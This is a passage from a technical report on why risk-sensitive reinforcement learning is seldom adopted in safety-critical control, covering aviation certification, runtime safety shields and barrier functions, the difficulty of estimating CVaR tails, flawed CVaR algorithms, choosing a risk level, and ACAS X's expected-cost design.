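In aviation, certification explains the first gap well. The European rules exclude reinforcement learning by name or by omission, and they exclude all learned models from the two highest assurance levels. The exclusion is also self-perpetuating. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that researchers can't properly study how simulators differ from real operations until a legal framework permits real operations, and that framework would depend partly on the results of such a study. Aviation has already accepted machine-optimized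 decision logic in the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, so novelty alone does not seem to be the obstacle.

Certification explains less outside aviation. A papermaker does not need an aviation regulator's permission to change a controller. The certification that DEPLOY-RL describes is the operator's own decision to trust a policy, and an operator who is free to use a policy but declines does not have enough evidence to trust it. Much of the regulators' caution comes from the same lack of evidence. If EASA opened level A to reinforcement learning, applicants would still have to show that their policies were safe, and few of them could.

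The second gap is different, because the rules classify models by learning technique and severity of failure, not by training objective. A defender could reply that this equal treatment is the problem. Risk-sensitive training costs more, requires someone to justify a risk level, and gets no credit from the certification authority, so a team with a limited budget will spend the money on tests instead. This is plausible, and it would favor risk-neutral training even under neutral rules. But the argument holds only if the risk measure doesn't improve test results. If a regulator or an independent team looks for failures in difficult conditions, as the AMLAS-RL verification team did, training against bad outcomes is a sensible way to prepare. Certification that rigorously tests for rare, bad outcomes could therefore make risk measures more common.

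How much risk-sensitive training would help depends on how rare the failure is. If a crash has a probability of one in a billion per one-hour flight, its penalty must be a billion points to lower the average return by one. CVaR at α = 0.05 gives the worst outcomes twenty times their normal weight, so the penalty must still be 50 million points to lower the score by the same amount. At the usual risk levels, then, a CVaR learner is nearly as insensitive to level A failures as a risk-neutral one, and an authority has good reason to refuse it credit at that level. A risk measure can make more difference at levels C and D, where tolerable failures are far more frequent. Those are also the levels that the first standards for learned models will cover.

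If certification kept risk measures out, they should appear where no authority applies these rules. The university satellite and the building chillers did not need approval under DO-178C, and neither used a named risk measure. Two systems can't settle the question, but both limited the danger with a separate check on the learned controller instead. Such a check can be simple enough for an auditor to trace line by line.

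## The case that shields make risk measures unnecessary

Engineers may leave risk measures out of training because they use a separate shield to prevent disasters. If a small, verifiable shield blocks every action that could lead to disaster, the learner can maximize its average return without a risk measure.

Suppose a shield catches every episode in which policy A from the start of this report would have lost 500, and ends it safely with a return of 0. A's mean rises from 4.9 to 9.9, and its CVaR at α = 0.05 rises from −92 to 8. Policy B still returns 4. A risk-neutral learner and a CVaR learner now both choose A, so the risk measure makes no difference.

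This arrangement is appealing because it is modular. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that checking the guard doesn't get harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when the controller changes. The controller can even be a person, whom nobody has to verify. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A guard called Auto GCAS (Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System) rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

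### What a shield has to work out

A car that has not hit anything may still be certain to. Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds. With speed v, delay τ and braking rate b, it needs a distance of

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 10 + 33.3 \approx 43\ \text{m}$$

At 30 meters the car is undamaged, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. A shield therefore has to keep the car out of collisions and out of every state that inevitably leads to one. The remaining states are the safe set. Shield designs differ mainly in how they find this set and what they do when the car reaches its edge.

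### Simplex: switch to a trusted controller

Seto and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software on a running system without endangering it. At every control step, the new controller outputs an action. A monitor predicts the next state and lets the action through if that state is in the safe set. Otherwise, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified takes over. The backup can keep the system inside the safe set from any state in it, so the system stays safe whatever the new controller outputs.

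For the car, the backup is full braking, and the safe set follows from the stopping distance. For many machines nobody can write down such a formula, but the monitor can instead simulate the backup maneuver from the predicted state and check that it ends somewhere safe. Auto GCAS does this by comparing the predicted path of its pull-up with a map of the terrain. The backup doesn't have to be able to do the controller's job.

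*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that designers must work out the switching rule separately for each system. If the rule hands control back too readily, the system may flip between controllers many times a second, which wears out actuators. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding its maneuver until the aircraft is clear. The approach is also limited by how well engineers can characterize the region from which the backup can recover, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out. If they underestimate that region, the backup takes over unnecessarily.

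### Shields from temporal logic: solve a game in advance

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield automatically from rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. Between 1 and 2 liters per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 liter per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds. The learner tries to save energy without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level.

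An algorithm turns the rules and the flow limits into a game with 602 states. The controller chooses the valve setting, and an imaginary opponent chooses the next water level from those the flow limits permit. The algorithm finds every state from which the controller can avoid ever breaking a rule, whatever the opponent does. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another such state. It therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because three seconds at 2 liters per second could take the tank from 94 liters to its limit.

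The shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or it can check the learner's choice and replace it if necessary. When it replaces an action, the designer has to decide how to score the learner's original choice. The designer can penalize the unsafe choice or give it the reward that the safe replacement earned. With the second option, unsafe choices carry no penalty and may end up in the learner's best policy. Alshiekh and colleagues see no problem with this as long as the shield stays on. But the learner has had no incentive to avoid unsafe actions, so if the shield fails, nothing else prevents them.

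### Control barrier functions: change the action as little as possible

A control barrier function, h, is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter requires every action to satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

where γ is a positive constant. This lets h shrink, but ever more slowly as it nears zero. If h starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−γt) after t seconds, so it never becomes negative.

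For the car, ignoring the delay, h can be the distance that would be left over after a full stop, d − v²/2b. If u is the car's acceleration, with braking negative, the condition becomes

$$u \le b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right)$$

At 20 m/s with γ = 1 per second, a car with 20 meters to spare may hold its speed but not accelerate. With 10 meters to spare it must brake at 3 m/s² or harder, and with nothing to spare it must brake fully. The filter then solves a small optimization problem at each step to find the permitted action closest to the learner's request:

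$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u}\ (u - u_{\text{des}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

If the learner commands braking at 4 m/s² with 10 meters to spare, the filter leaves the command unchanged. If the learner commands acceleration, the filter makes the car brake at 3 m/s² instead. With several inputs, such as steering and braking, solving the same optimization problem gives the smallest combined change.

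The car slows gradually this way, whereas a Simplex switch would do nothing until the last moment and then brake fully. Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier filters eliminate the flipping between commands but require more computation. The 2026 paper on regions of attraction, by contrast, lists this flipping, or chattering, as a drawback of safety filters, and describes Simplex as better suited to small real-time computers.

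### A standard for guarded controllers

Aviation has a standard for this arrangement, ASTM F3269, first published in 2017. The current edition is ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to the line-by-line evidence that certification usually requires. ASTM wrote it for unmanned aircraft but says it may also apply to aspects of manned ones. A reseller's listing includes "reinforcement learning" among the standard's keywords, and one of the standard's appendices works through an example of a machine-learning autopilot.

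*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains how the working group revised the first edition of the standard. The guard must meet the assurance level that the guarded function would otherwise need, so a level A function needs a level A guard. The aircraft may operate only in conditions where the applicant has a monitor that can detect the learned controller's misbehavior and a recovery function that can deal with it. In return, the controller can remain unassured, and developers can improve it after approval with little recertification.

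Like the certification rules, the standard does not address the training objective, but a team that has already paid for a level A guard has less reason to train cautiously as well.

### When the guarantee is about the wrong road

On a wet road the same car may brake at only 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is then 10 + 50 = 60 meters. A shield built for dry roads still lets the car come within 43 meters at full speed. It then brakes, and the car hits the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s. The proof behind the shield is still valid, but it is a proof about a dry road. (A CVaR policy trained only on dry roads would have the same blind spot.)

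The designer could assume the road is always wet. If every car kept its full stopping distance, this assumption would cut a lane's capacity at 20 m/s by about a quarter. The car could instead estimate its grip, but then the safety guarantee would depend on that estimate.

The shield depends on other measurements too. If the speedometer reads 18 m/s when the car is doing 20, the shield calculates a stopping distance of 36 meters, and on a dry road the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. A faulty navigation unit could in principle make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so its designers required it not to act when a system it relies on has failed. This is sensible, but it leaves the pilot without protection during those failures.

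Shields can also run out of safe actions. If a pedestrian steps out 30 meters ahead, no braking command satisfies the constraint, and the controller has to choose among bad outcomes. A hard constraint can't rank them, whereas a risk measure is meant to. Shields also cover only the hazards that someone listed, and separate shields can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent hazard first, so an aircraft avoiding the ground might cross into a forbidden zone.

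Too much caution can also leave people less safe. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. Its designers ranked collision prevention third, after doing no harm and not interfering. They also let pilots choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying. Choosing a buffer, like choosing a risk level, means deciding how much danger to accept.

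If the shield catches nine in ten of policy A's disasters, A's mean is 9.4 and a risk-neutral learner still prefers it. But A's CVaR is −2, so a CVaR learner chooses policy B. The two learners agree on A only if the shield catches at least 96 percent of the disasters, so caution in training still matters if the shield has even modest gaps.

### Certificates that engineers can repair

Researchers have recently tried to keep the guarantee up to date as the world changes. A barrier certificate is a function, much like h, that proves a particular policy is safe without a filter to correct its actions. It can be a neural network that is trained along with the policy and then checked, but a new obstacle may invalidate it. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) monitors the policy and certificate together, so that a violated certificate condition can prompt a repair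 even if the system has not yet done anything unsafe.

In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) confine certificate repair to a box around each new obstacle. They first adjust only the last layer of the certificate network, which is a fast linear optimization problem. If that fails, they adjust the policy too, and as a last resort they retrain both within the box. They tested this on four simulated control problems, adding five obstacles to each.

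The method repaired every case. Most repairs after the first obstacle took 11 to 87 seconds, but the first one for a simulated pendulum took more than 15 minutes. Retraining from scratch usually failed to finish within two hours. After five obstacles, the repaired policies had lost an average of 16.2 percent of the original reward.

Lv and colleagues also compared their method with a shield over 200 runs. On one problem with three obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times and 97 percent of its runs succeeded, compared with 100 percent for the repaired policy. So a shield can fail even in a small simulated problem.

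These repairs still require a correct model of the system's dynamics and a perception system that has detected the obstacle. They are also slow for road driving. A car at 20 m/s travels about 280 meters during a 14-second repair, so something else must keep it safe in the meantime. Lv and colleagues intend the repairs for mines and inspection routes, where a robot passes the same new obstacle repeatedly.

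### Where shields and risk measures meet

Hobbs and colleagues divide safe reinforcement learning into work that changes the objective to reduce risk and work that adds a shield. The division blurs once the shield's designer admits uncertainty. Let f be the car's shortfall, the stopping distance it needs minus the distance it has, so that it crashes if f is positive. A designer who doesn't know the state of the road might limit the probability of a crash:

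$$P(f > 0) \le \alpha$$

This is a chance constraint. Stanford's lecture slides *Chance Constrained Optimization* show that it is the same as a limit on value at risk, so it takes no account of how bad the crash is. Problems with such constraints can also be very hard to solve. In *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) replace the constraints with ones that are convex, so a solver can find the best answer efficiently, and conservative, so any answer it finds also satisfies the original constraint.

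CVaR provides one of these replacements. For any positive number a, the quantity max(0, 1 + f/a) is never negative and is greater than 1 whenever the car crashes. Its average is therefore at least the probability of a crash, and keeping that average at or below α is enough to satisfy the chance constraint. Multiplying by a/α and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ f + a)\right] - a \le 0$$

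The designer may choose the a that minimizes the left side, and that minimum is the CVaR of f at level α. A CVaR of zero or less therefore guarantees a crash probability of at most α. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Chance Constrained Optimization* gives this derivation.

Suppose that the road is wet 3 percent of the time, the shield can't tell, and α is 0.05. The three kinds of constraint then require different distances at 20 m/s:

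| Constraint | Distance required | Impact speed on a wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | 43 m | 11.5 m/s |
| CVaR constraint | 53 m | 7.3 m/s |
| Hard constraint for both roads | 60 m | no impact |

The chance constraint does not account for wet roads because they occur less than 5 percent of the time. The CVaR constraint adds 10 meters, which still permits a crash on every wet road, though at a lower speed.

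Researchers have already built CVaR into barrier functions. *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions* (2020) does so for a two-legged robot by requiring the CVaR of h at the next step to be at least a fixed fraction of the current h. *A Risk-Aware Control* (2023) requires a similar condition to hold under the worst distribution in a specified family, which also protects against some errors in the model. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) replaces an intractable chance constraint with a CVaR constraint in a controller that steers a vehicle around vulnerable road users.

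Training a risk-neutral learner behind such a filter would not count as risk-sensitive training, even though the machine would use a risk measure every time it moved. Shields could therefore explain part of the second gap without making risk measures unnecessary, because some risk measures may have moved into the shield. The satellite and the chillers fit the simpler version of the argument, since each had a separate check and a harmless fallback. Shields don't explain the first gap. Simplex dates from 1998 and ASTM's standard from 2017, so if a shield made any learner acceptable, learned controllers should be common by now.

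Moving the risk measure into the shield doesn't make it easier to compute. These filters apply their limit at every step, so a filter that runs ten times a second and allows a 5 percent chance of violation could break its condition about 30 times a minute. Most violations would be harmless, since h can shrink faster than the condition allows and still be positive, but a designer who wants a low risk for the whole journey needs to allow a far smaller chance at each step. According to the Stanford slides, a confidence level of 99.9 percent is "meaningless" unless the designer is sure about the tails of the distribution.

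## The case that tail estimates are too unreliable

CVaR at a small α depends on rare outcomes, so an agent has few examples from which to learn it. Even if CVaR is the right objective in principle, an estimate from a realistic number of episodes could be misleading. This could help explain the second gap.

### How noisy the estimate is

The usual way to estimate CVaR is to run N episodes, sort them by return and average the worst αN. Insurers do the same with simulated losses, and two actuaries, Manistre and Hancock (2005), in *Variance of the CTE Estimator*, derived a formula for the error in large samples. (CTE, or conditional tail expectation, is their name for CVaR.) For returns, the variance of the estimate is about

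$$\frac{v + (1-\alpha)\,m^2}{\alpha N}$$

where v is the variance of the returns within the tail and m is the distance from the quantile at the tail's edge to the tail's average. The denominator is the number of episodes in the tail. With α = 0.01 and 1,000 episodes, the estimate is an average of ten.

If returns follow a bell curve, the standard error of CVaR at α = 0.01 is about 4.6 times that of the mean, so estimating CVaR as precisely as the mean takes about 21 times as many episodes. Policy A's returns have a heavier tail than a bell curve. After a thousand episodes, the standard error is 1.6 for its mean of 4.9 and 32 for its CVaR of −92 at α = 0.05.

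How much that noise matters depends on what the estimate is for. Policy B always returns 4, so the two policies differ by 96 points on CVaR, which is three standard errors. On the mean they differ by 0.9, about half a standard error. The same thousand episodes are therefore enough to reject A on CVaR but far too few to prefer it on the mean. A risk measure magnifies the noise, but it also magnifies the difference between policies that really do differ in the tail.

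In *Summary of "Variance of the CTE Estimator"* (2008), Manistre and Hancock warn that no set of formulas works in all circumstances, because the error depends on the sample size, the estimation method and the distribution. An engineer who doesn't know the shape of the tail therefore can't tell how wrong the estimate is.

### Failures too rare to appear

A failure with a one-in-a-million probability per episode has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in 100,000 episodes. If it doesn't appear, neither the estimated CVaR nor the estimated mean will reflect it.

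To rule out a failure probability above p with 95 percent confidence, testers need about 3/p episodes without a failure, and more if one occurs. A threshold of one in a million requires about three million episodes. Aviation's target of one in a billion per flight hour requires about three billion hours, which would take a thousand aircraft flying continuously about 340 years.

This problem is much older than learned controllers. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that classical statistical methods require impractical amounts of testing for ordinary life-critical software. Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it kills no more often than American drivers do. Littlewood, in *The Problems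 of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at the most demanding level, while another part acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

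Engineers can fall back on traceable requirements for conventional software but not for a neural network, so the arithmetic mainly explains the first gap. It can't explain why they would choose a risk-neutral learner over a risk-sensitive one, since both are equally untested against a failure nobody has seen.

### Learning from the worst few episodes

The second gap concerns less extreme tails, such as the worst 1 or 5 percent, which an agent does encounter in training but has trouble learning from. Policy-gradient methods adjust a network so that actions that led to better returns become more likely. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls them the most popular way to optimize CVaR. The standard version runs a batch of N episodes and learns only from the worst αN. With a batch of 400 and α = 0.05, it learns from 20 episodes and uses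 the other 380 only to find the cutoff. Greenberg and colleagues put the loss of efficiency at a factor of 1/α, which is 20 in this example.

Discarding the good episodes does more than waste computing time. Each of the worst episodes changes the policy in proportion to

$$R_i - \hat q_\alpha$$

where Rᵢ is the episode's return and q̂ is the estimated quantile. If the worst returns are all the same, every one of these differences is zero and the policy stops changing. The batch may contain excellent episodes, but the optimizer never receives them. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

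The demonstration used a simulated maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step loses 1 point, up to a total of 32. The short path runs past a guard post, where in 20 percent of episodes a guard takes a toll that averages 32 points but can be far larger. The short path has the better average return, but in the worst 5 percent of episodes the toll averages about 76 points, so the policy with the best CVaR takes the long path.

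The CVaR learner failed to learn this. During training, up to half the episodes in a batch took the long path, but none of them were among the worst 5 percent. In most batches, none of the worst 20 episodes met the guard or the target, and all 20 returned exactly −32, so the update was zero.

Larger batches don't help. If a fraction β of episodes ties for the worst return, with β greater than α, the probability that the learner escapes within n updates is at most

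$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

With a quarter of episodes tied, α = 0.05 and batches of 400, the chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million. Starting from a policy trained to maximize average return doesn't help either, because that policy already tends to take the short path.

Their driving test gave a worse result for risk measures. A simulated car had to follow an erratic lead car that occasionally braked hard. At α = 0.01, each update came from four episodes, and the resulting driver had a worse CVaR than one trained on the plain average. A team that got this result on its own problem would have a very good reason to drop the risk measure.

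### Algorithms that optimize something else

More data will not fix an algorithm that optimizes the wrong quantity. One distributional shortcut is to choose, at each step, the action with the best CVaR over the rest of the episode. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, proved that this shortcut can miss both the best policy for whole-episode CVaR and the best policy for a different objective, which applies CVaR afresh at each step.

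In a numerical version of their counterexample, there is a 0.8 probability that an episode returns 1 and ends. Otherwise, the agent reaches a second state, where it can take 0.01 for certain or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. With α = 0.1, the agent takes the 0.01 because the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes are all zero. One episode in five then returns 0.01, so the CVaR of the whole episode is 0.01. If the agent always gambled, only 4 percent of episodes would return nothing, and the CVaR would be 0.6.

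The agent went wrong because it had already had bad luck when it reached the second state. The worst tenth of outcomes from there is the worst 2 percent of all episodes, so the agent was guarding against the worst 2 percent when its designer had asked for the worst 10 percent. Lim and Malik also tried the shortcut on the video game Asterix at α = 0.25. After 30 million training steps, it did worse than risk-neutral training on both the mean and the CVaR. The test covered only one game with three random seeds, and they note that longer training might change the outcome.

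A second popular method failed even though people had published proofs that it worked. Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015 to add the current risk level to the state and then solve for CVaR one step at a time. Others built on the method for years, including for automated vehicle planning. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) refuted it with a counterexample that has a single decision.

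Half of the episodes start in a state with a reward of 10. The other half start in a state where the agent can accept 0 or gamble, losing 50 with probability 0.4 and winning 100 with probability 0.6. At α = 0.5, accepting 0 gives a CVaR of 0, and gambling gives −14. The best CVaR is therefore 0, but the method calculates it as 4.

The extra 4 points arise because the method reverses the order of play in the robust version of CVaR, where an adversary distorts the probabilities. A real agent has to commit to a policy before the adversary responds, but the method lets the agent choose its action already knowing the distortion. The adversary's best choice puts 60 percent of the weight on the second state, which makes both actions worth 4, a value no policy can achieve in practice.

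Godbout and Durand (2025) showed in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the value this method assigns to a policy is always at least as high as the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also found a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal at every risk level, which undermines the hope of training one agent and adjusting its caution afterwards. They recommend training for a specific risk level instead.

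The entropic risk measure causes numerical problems with good returns as well as disastrous ones. At β = 1, a return of 200 becomes e⁻²⁰⁰, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero, so a good episode and a better one look identical. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* tests this on a standard task, balancing a pole on a cart. With cautious settings, a critic that learned the exponential directly had values and gradients near zero, and it learned an optimal policy at only one of the four settings tried. The problem also occurs without neural networks. At a more extreme setting, a lookup table produced a policy that couldn't reach its goal on a small grid.

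### What can be repaired

Most of these faults have at least a partial remedy. The standard remedy for noise is importance sampling, in which the tester runs dangerous conditions more often than they occur and gives each such episode a smaller weight. Suppose a tester can make policy A's disaster happen in 20 percent of simulated episodes instead of 1 percent, and counts each one as a twentieth. The standard error of the CVaR then falls from 32 to about 6 for the same thousand episodes. But the tester must know which conditions lead to disaster and how often they really occur. If the true frequency is double the assumed one, the estimate will be wrong despite its small standard error.

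Greenberg and colleagues' algorithm, CeSoR, learns which conditions produce the worst returns and samples more of them during training. It also starts with α = 1, so that the optimizer receives the successful episodes, and lowers α gradually over the first 80 percent of training. CeSoR learned the long path through the maze and cut the CVaR cost in the driving test by 28 percent. The maze required both parts of the method. Without the gradual schedule, training still left out the successful episodes, and without the extra sampling, the learner settled on the short path. CeSoR needs control over the training conditions. A simulator provides that control, but only for the hazards that someone put into it.

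Extreme value theory takes the opposite approach and extrapolates from moderately bad outcomes to terrible ones. Suppose 1 percent of losses exceed 100 and 0.25 percent exceed 200. If the share keeps falling by a factor of four each time the loss doubles, 0.01 percent will exceed 1,000. *Estimating the Conditional Tail Expectation in the Case of Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Necir, Rassoul and Zitikis, 2010) uses this theory to estimate CVaR even when the variance is infinite and the usual error formula fails. The theory suits hazards with measurable near misses, such as car collisions, where the gap between two cars can be recorded. It would not help with policy A, which returns either 10 or −500 and so has no moderately bad outcomes to extrapolate from.

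The faulty recursions are harder to repair. Lim and Malik had the agent track the reward so far and judge each action against the reward it still needs. This did better than the shortcut on stock options and on Asterix. But *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that Lim and Malik did not prove their procedure converges, and *Beyond CVaR* (2025) points out that they covered only the special case in which the best policy needs no memory. Hau and colleagues confirm that older methods that add the accumulated reward to the state remain correct, but these methods are slow because they have to learn a value for every possible running total. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), most current methods still search only among policies that depend on the present state alone, which isn't enough to find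 the best CVaR.

The convergence proofs for better gradient estimators are easy to overrate. Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024) proved in *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* that their CVaR method converges to a stationary point, a policy at which the gradient is zero. This doesn't guarantee a good policy, since the learner stuck in the maze was also at a stationary point.

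The numerical problem has the most convincing fix. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco have the network learn the logarithm of the exponential value, then rescale and clip the updates. Their method found an optimal policy at all four settings on the cart and pole and beat an earlier entropic method on three simulated robots. They say that some instability may remain and that users still have to tune β for each task.

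### Harm, or less good than promised?

When safety is the aim, noise alone is a weak argument for risk-neutral training, which also misses failures that don't appear in its data. With only 100 episodes of policy A, there is a 37 percent chance that the data include no disaster, in which case both learners wrongly value A at 10 and choose it. With exactly one disaster, the estimated mean is 4.9 and the risk-neutral learner still chooses A, while the estimated CVaR is −92 and the CVaR learner switches to B. Across all cases, the CVaR learner picks the safe policy 63 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the risk-neutral learner.

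A tail estimate that misses disasters becomes harmful when someone believes it. Suppose a search compares twenty policies, all as dangerous as A, on 100 episodes each. At least one policy will almost certainly have no disasters, and the search will select it. In a risk-neutral search, its estimated mean return will be 10, when the true mean is 4.9. In a CVaR search, the estimated mean for the worst 5 percent of episodes will also be 10, when the true value is −92. An operator who sees the CVaR estimate might reasonably decide that the shield is no longer worth keeping. Fresh test episodes would usually expose the error, provided that the operator runs enough of them.

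The algorithmic failures are different because they can make the policy itself worse than it would have been without a risk measure. The driving test and Asterix are both examples, though both are games, and CeSoR shows that the driving failure was avoidable. They still show that a team can't add a risk measure to a working system and assume that the tail will improve.

Lim and Malik published in 2022 and Hau and colleagues in 2023, so their results can't explain why engineers avoided risk measures before then. Some teams may have tried one, seen it fail and not reported it. The amount of data needed is a more straightforward deterrent, but how much it matters depends on where the data come from. Each of Greenberg and colleagues' three tests took only a few hours on an eight-core machine, so a twentyfold loss of data is tolerable there. It would not be tolerable on real equipment such as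 a building's chillers, where a learner would need five years to collect as many tail episodes as a risk-neutral learner collects of all kinds in three months.

The easiest way to stabilize the estimate is to raise α. At α = 0.25, the estimate uses the worst quarter of episodes, but a disaster gets only four times its normal weight, compared with a hundred times at α = 0.01. A designer who chooses 0.25 because training is stable there has also decided how much danger is acceptable, based only on training stability.

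## The case that no one can justify a risk level

A team that chooses α = 0.25 because training is stable at that value cannot give an assessor a good reason for not choosing 0.1. Deriving α from a safety target would give a better justification, but this is difficult because α and safety targets measure different things.

### A fraction of trips is not a failure rate

Engineers state safety targets as failures per hour or per mile, but the risk level α is a fraction of episodes, ranked by a return that combines delay, comfort and harm. Suppose a delivery robot crashes once in a million trips. With α at 5 percent, the worst trips number 50,000, of which one contains a crash and the other 49,999 may just have been slow.

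If the objective deducts 1 point for each minute of delay and 1,000 points for a crash, and the slow trips average 30 minutes late, then eliminating crashes improves the CVaR by about 0.02 points, the same as making the slow trips 1.2 seconds faster. The crash penalty would have to be about 1.5 million points for crashes to affect the CVaR as much as the delays do. The designer therefore still has to decide how bad a crash is compared with a late parcel, even after choosing α.

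Shrinking α to one in a million would fill the tail with crashes, but the agent would then learn from only about one episode in a million. The designer could instead score crashes separately, with a cost of 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. If the crash probability p is below α, the CVaR of that cost is p/α. Minimizing CVaR then means minimizing p, which a risk-neutral learner would also do. CVaR can change the decision only if harm varies in severity or the return also measures something other than harm.

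The meaning of α also depends on where an episode ends. If the operator counts a day of 20 trips as one episode, crashes make up one in 2,500 of the worst 5 percent of episodes instead of one in 50,000, even though the robot's driving and its crash rate per mile are unchanged.

### One judgment per trip or one per step

The designer must also decide when to apply the risk measure. A static risk measure applies once, to the return of the whole episode. It is easy to explain, but an agent that recalculates it during the episode may abandon its original plan.

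The agent in Lim and Malik's counterexample did this when it took the certain 0.01 instead of gambling. To follow the best plan for α = 0.1, it would have needed a level of 0.5 in the second state, because only one episode in five gets there and the worst half of those make up the worst tenth of all episodes. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026), a finance paper, cites a 2016 proof by Godin that static CVaR generally corresponds to a changing level like this, and notes that working out the sequence of levels is not trivial. A robot that becomes bolder after bad luck, as the best plan in the counterexample requires, would be hard to defend to an assessor.

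*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives an example of the opposite problem. At α = 2/3, a robot judges a task too risky at the start, even though it would judge the same task acceptable one step later, whatever happened in that step.

A nested risk measure avoids these reversals by applying the measure afresh at each step to the next reward and the risk of everything after it:

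$$\rho = r_0 + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(r_1 + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(r_2 + \cdots)\big)$$

The caution compounds with each step. At α = 0.1, each step can multiply the weight of a bad outcome by ten, so ten steps can multiply the weight of a bad path by ten billion. Suppose a walking robot has a 10 percent chance of slipping at each of ten steps. It slips once per walk on average, and about 2.8 times in the worst tenth of walks. The nested measure gives ten slips, which has a probability of one in ten billion, and the robot plans as if that were certain. Using a level of about 0.35 at each step would bring the figure back to about 2.8, but a different slip rate or number of steps would require a different level. Doubling the rate at which the robot makes decisions squares the largest possible weight.

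*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) calls nested measures typically hard to interpret, and *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) calls them the more conservative choice. Majumdar and Pavone still recommend them for sequential decisions, but leave open whether a measure can be both consistent and easy to interpret. CVaR also ignores improvements outside the tail, so several policies can tie for best, and *Beyond CVaR* points out that even nested CVaR does not guarantee that all of them are consistent over time.

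### Raising the penalty instead

A designer can avoid all this by increasing the penalty for failure. If the penalty for policy A's disaster is P points, the policy's mean return is 9.9 − 0.01P, which is below policy B's 4 once P exceeds 590. Raising the penalty from 500 to 600 therefore makes a risk-neutral learner choose B. The team keeps its standard algorithm and learns from every episode, and the learner's plans never reverse because expected returns obey the Bellman equation.

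In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) found that learned robot navigation systems typically did little for safety beyond adding a collision cost and varying the simulator. Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting costs in this way can turn into "cost function hacking" and make a robot behave irrationally. But adjusting costs has worked in a prominent case in aviation.

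### ACAS X: expected cost in the cockpit

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its logic by hand as a large collection of rules. One revision with only a few changes took nearly six years. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory began developing its replacement, ACAS X, for the FAA around 2009.

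Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* how they built the system. Engineers write a probabilistic model of how the aircraft may move and how pilots may respond, and they assign a numerical penalty to each undesirable event. A computer then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. At each earlier time step, it calculates the expected penalty of every possible advisory in each situation and records the advisory with the lowest. The resulting table covers up to 10 million situations and takes about ten minutes to compute. The aircraft's computer looks up the current situation in it once a second.

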